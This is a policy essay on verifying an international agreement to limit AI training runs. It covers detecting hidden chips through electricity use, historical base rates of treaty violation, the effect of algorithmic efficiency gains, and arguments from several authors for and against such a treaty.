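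Parshall is more optimistic than Scher and Thiergart about finding small sites through their electricity use. Sixteen H100s with cooling use as much power as 20 American homes, and they run day and night, unlike most businesses. A Canadian utility once found illegal cannabis farms of about that size by comparing the power it sent out with the power its meters recorded, and cut power theft by more than 80%. But innocent buildings could also trigger alarms. One dataset suggests that about eight of the 492,000 American commercial buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts have a similarly flat pattern of use, and another suggests about 3,700.

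Parshall's method is meant to catch private violators, and it leaves out sites that generate their own electricity. A cheating government could falsify its utility's records or put the chips on a military base. The method would help the US government police American companies much more than it would help the Chinese government check on the US government.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas companies are driving AI. This adds potential violators, because a company might break the rules for profit without its government's knowledge. But companies also have lawyers, auditors and staff who can resign, so their violations may come to light sooner than a state's.

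The number of chips needed for a given model falls as algorithms improve, which has no parallel in nuclear weapons. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that pace, a model that takes 20,000 chips today would take about 80 of the same chips in five years. At Parshall's slower rate under a treaty, 50% a year, it would take about 2,600.

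### Turning past rates into an estimate

The table applies three historical rates to an agreement with two members. It counts only serious violations, such as hiding chips or secretly starting a banned training run, not late paperwork.

| Reference class | Record | Violations per 100 member-years | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six treaties between Washington and Moscow on nuclear arms and missile defences | 3 in 208 member-years | 1.4 | 25% |
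| NPT members that built an enrichment or plutonium plant | 6 of 23 members, over about 45 years each | 0.6 | 11% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention members that declared stockpiles | 3 of 8 members, over about 200 member-years in all | 1.5 | 26% |

The treaties between Washington and Moscow are the closest political match to an agreement on AI chips, because they bound two rivals that already had the technology. The NPT group is a better match for an inspected dual-use industry. The chemical group shows how often states held back part of what they already owned, which is probably how a violation of a chip agreement would begin.

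These rates rest on very few cases. Moscow committed all three violations in the first row. With only three events, the true rate for that row could plausibly lie between 0.3 and 4.2 per 100 member-years. Neither China nor the United States has a proven violation in any of the three groups, so the estimate describes an average capable rival better than it describes either country.

The starting point here is the Washington–Moscow rate of 1.4. The adjustments to it are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

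| Judgement | Low | Central | High | Ten-year chance if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 17–38% |
| Past violations that nobody discovered | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 2 | 26–45% |
| Civilian value and private owners | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 3 | 26–59% |
| Narrow chip supply and on-site inspection | × 0.5 | × 0.7 | × 1 | 27–47% |

Multiplying the central values (1.4 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.7) gives about 2.2 violations per 100 member-years. The chance that at least one of the two members commits a serious violation within ten years is then 36%. That chance ranges from 6% with every low value to 85% with every high value, but all four judgements are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the range is about 14% to 65%.

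The judgement about civilian value and private owners affects the estimate most, and it is the hardest to base on history because none of the three groups involved a technology that a large part of the economy wanted. A multiplier of 3 may be too low if governments come to think that the first country to build a much more capable AI would dominate the others.

A violation that completes a banned run before anyone detects it is less likely, and estimating its probability requires two more judgements. The first is that half of violations (range 30% to 90%) would go as far as a full banned run. Only one of Moscow's three violations broke a treaty's central limit, but all three violators in the chemical group had working weapons.

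The second judgement is that half of the completed runs would finish undetected, with a range of 20% to 80%. In nine of the 11 cases whose detection times are known, nobody had a credible suspicion within two years. The estimate is lower than the roughly 80% this record suggests because a site with 20,000 chips is fairly conspicuous and inspectors would be tracking new chips from the factory.

Together these give a central estimate of about 10% within ten years, with a range of 2% to 30%. Civilian value and private ownership again make the largest difference, moving the estimate between 7% and 20%. The chance of finishing undetected moves it between 4% and 16%.

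If the agreement had ten members, each as likely to cheat as each of the original two, the chance of any serious violation would rise from 36% to 89%, and the chance of a completed secret run from about 10% to 42%. The ten-member figures are probably too high, because most additional members would be less capable than the United States or China. Keeping the agreement small also carries a risk, since a member could rent or hide chips in countries outside it.

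The estimate also assumes that the forbidden capability always takes 10^27 operations, and this assumption matters more than any row in the table. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a lawful run at half the limit could produce that capability within about eight months. At Parshall's slower rate, it would take about 20 months. The agreement could then fail to prevent the capability even if every state complied.

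Negotiators could lower the limit every year to keep up, but each cut would ban smaller runs, which are easier to hide. If detection became impossible while the violation rate stayed the same, the chance of a completed secret run would double to about 20%. But the violation rate would probably rise, since cheating is more attractive when nobody can detect it.

### The case for a treaty

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes a much stricter, worldwide treaty. Scher, who also co-wrote the 2024 verification report, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects AI far more capable than humans to kill everyone unless its makers learn to control it. The treaty would ban large training runs, monitor medium-sized ones and move chips into facilities watched by a new international agency. Countries that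 stayed out would face export controls. Violators would face sanctions and, as a last resort, attacks on their data centres.

The treaty would also ban research that makes AI more capable, because limits on chips alone would let algorithms keep improving. The ban would address the problem of the lawful run, but it would be very hard to enforce. Scher suggests interviewing researchers, placing auditors in companies and tracking where experts work, but is not sure these measures would succeed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods, ranked by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks.

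One difference Scher lists between AI and nuclear weapons is that superintelligence could be self-destructive. A state that built an uncontrollable AI would be destroyed along with everyone else, whereas a nuclear bomb would give its builder an advantage. Leaders who believed this might be less tempted to cheat than under most arms-control treaties. But a leader who expected to keep control of the system would see an enormous advantage in building it.

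Scher also expects small data centres to be hard to find, and fears that both superpowers would set some chips aside before the inspectors arrived. Delay would make verification harder, because once AI systems do most AI research, inspectors would have to check how finished models are used as well as whether anyone is training new ones.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues focus on how an inspectorate should work. It would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services as a first layer, and send inspectors to investigate anomalies as a second. The most original part is a challenge inspection that starts automatically when the data cross a set threshold. This would spare governments the political risk of accusing a rival, which is one reason no state has used the challenge inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

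Inspections prompted by unusual electricity use would work only if false alarms were rare, since governments would otherwise soon resist them. Recruiting inspectors would also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### The case against

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that AI does not suit "count-and-cap" agreements. One model can draft a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help design a protein on the same day without any change that an inspector could see. They expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They want the United States to deny China chips and chipmaking tools instead of making such an agreement.

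Dodge and Hochberg are right that inspectors can learn little about what people do with a model by counting chips. But an agreement on training would limit how the model is made, and inspectors can measure the chips and electricity that a large training run uses. Dodge and Hochberg call such inputs impossible to inspect, yet the export controls they prefer also depend on knowing where the chips are. They disclose that Anthropic's AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, after a conversation with one of them.

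The political objection is harder to answer. The NPT required little of the five recognised nuclear powers, which were the states best able to defy it, but an AI agreement would restrain the countries leading in AI. The reward for cheating is also greater when everyone else has stopped, because the only country with a forbidden AI system might gain a decisive advantage. And if a single forbidden system could cause a catastrophe, it would not be enough to match the NPT's record, in which one of 186 members acquired nuclear weapons.

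Daley supports limited monitoring but warns of three problems. Inspectors who confirm the size of a training run may also learn how a rival's best laboratory works and which data centres serve its military. AI tools that improve monitoring also extract more secrets from the same data, so better monitoring can make a government less willing to accept it. Finally, technical experts cannot decide how much uncertainty is tolerable. In the 1963 talks on a full nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, but neither side based its number on seismology.

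Daley fears that these problems make each other worse. A government that worries about spying will restrict access, the remaining doubt will help domestic opponents demand more access, and that demand will increase the worry about spying. Daley still thinks it is reasonable to monitor large training runs for now, because they need a lot of chips, power and coordination. The agreement would give early warning, and it would have to change as other ways of improving models, such as letting them reason for longer, became more important.

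### The facts in dispute

Experiments could settle some of this disagreement. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of a treaty to fail as violations require fewer chips, while Parshall thinks that electricity data could expose even 16 chips in many settings. A government could test this by hiding small clusters in its own country and asking a separate team to find them. Similar trials could measure how much secret information leaks through a monitoring device. Daley recommends starting joint tests before negotiations, as seismologists did for the nuclear test ban, though their work took two decades.

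It is harder to estimate how fast algorithms will improve. A rate of 50% a year under a treaty is an assumption, and no country has tried to enforce a research ban that would show whether it is realistic. A fixed limit would stay useful for a couple of years if algorithms improved by 50% a year, but only for some months if they improved threefold a year.

Scher also disagrees with Dodge and Hochberg about what a violator would gain. Scher warns that a superintelligence nobody could control would kill its makers too, while Dodge and Hochberg see advanced AI as a source of national power that China would be foolish to give up. Inspectors cannot settle that question, and what leaders believe about it may affect the violation rate more than inspections do.
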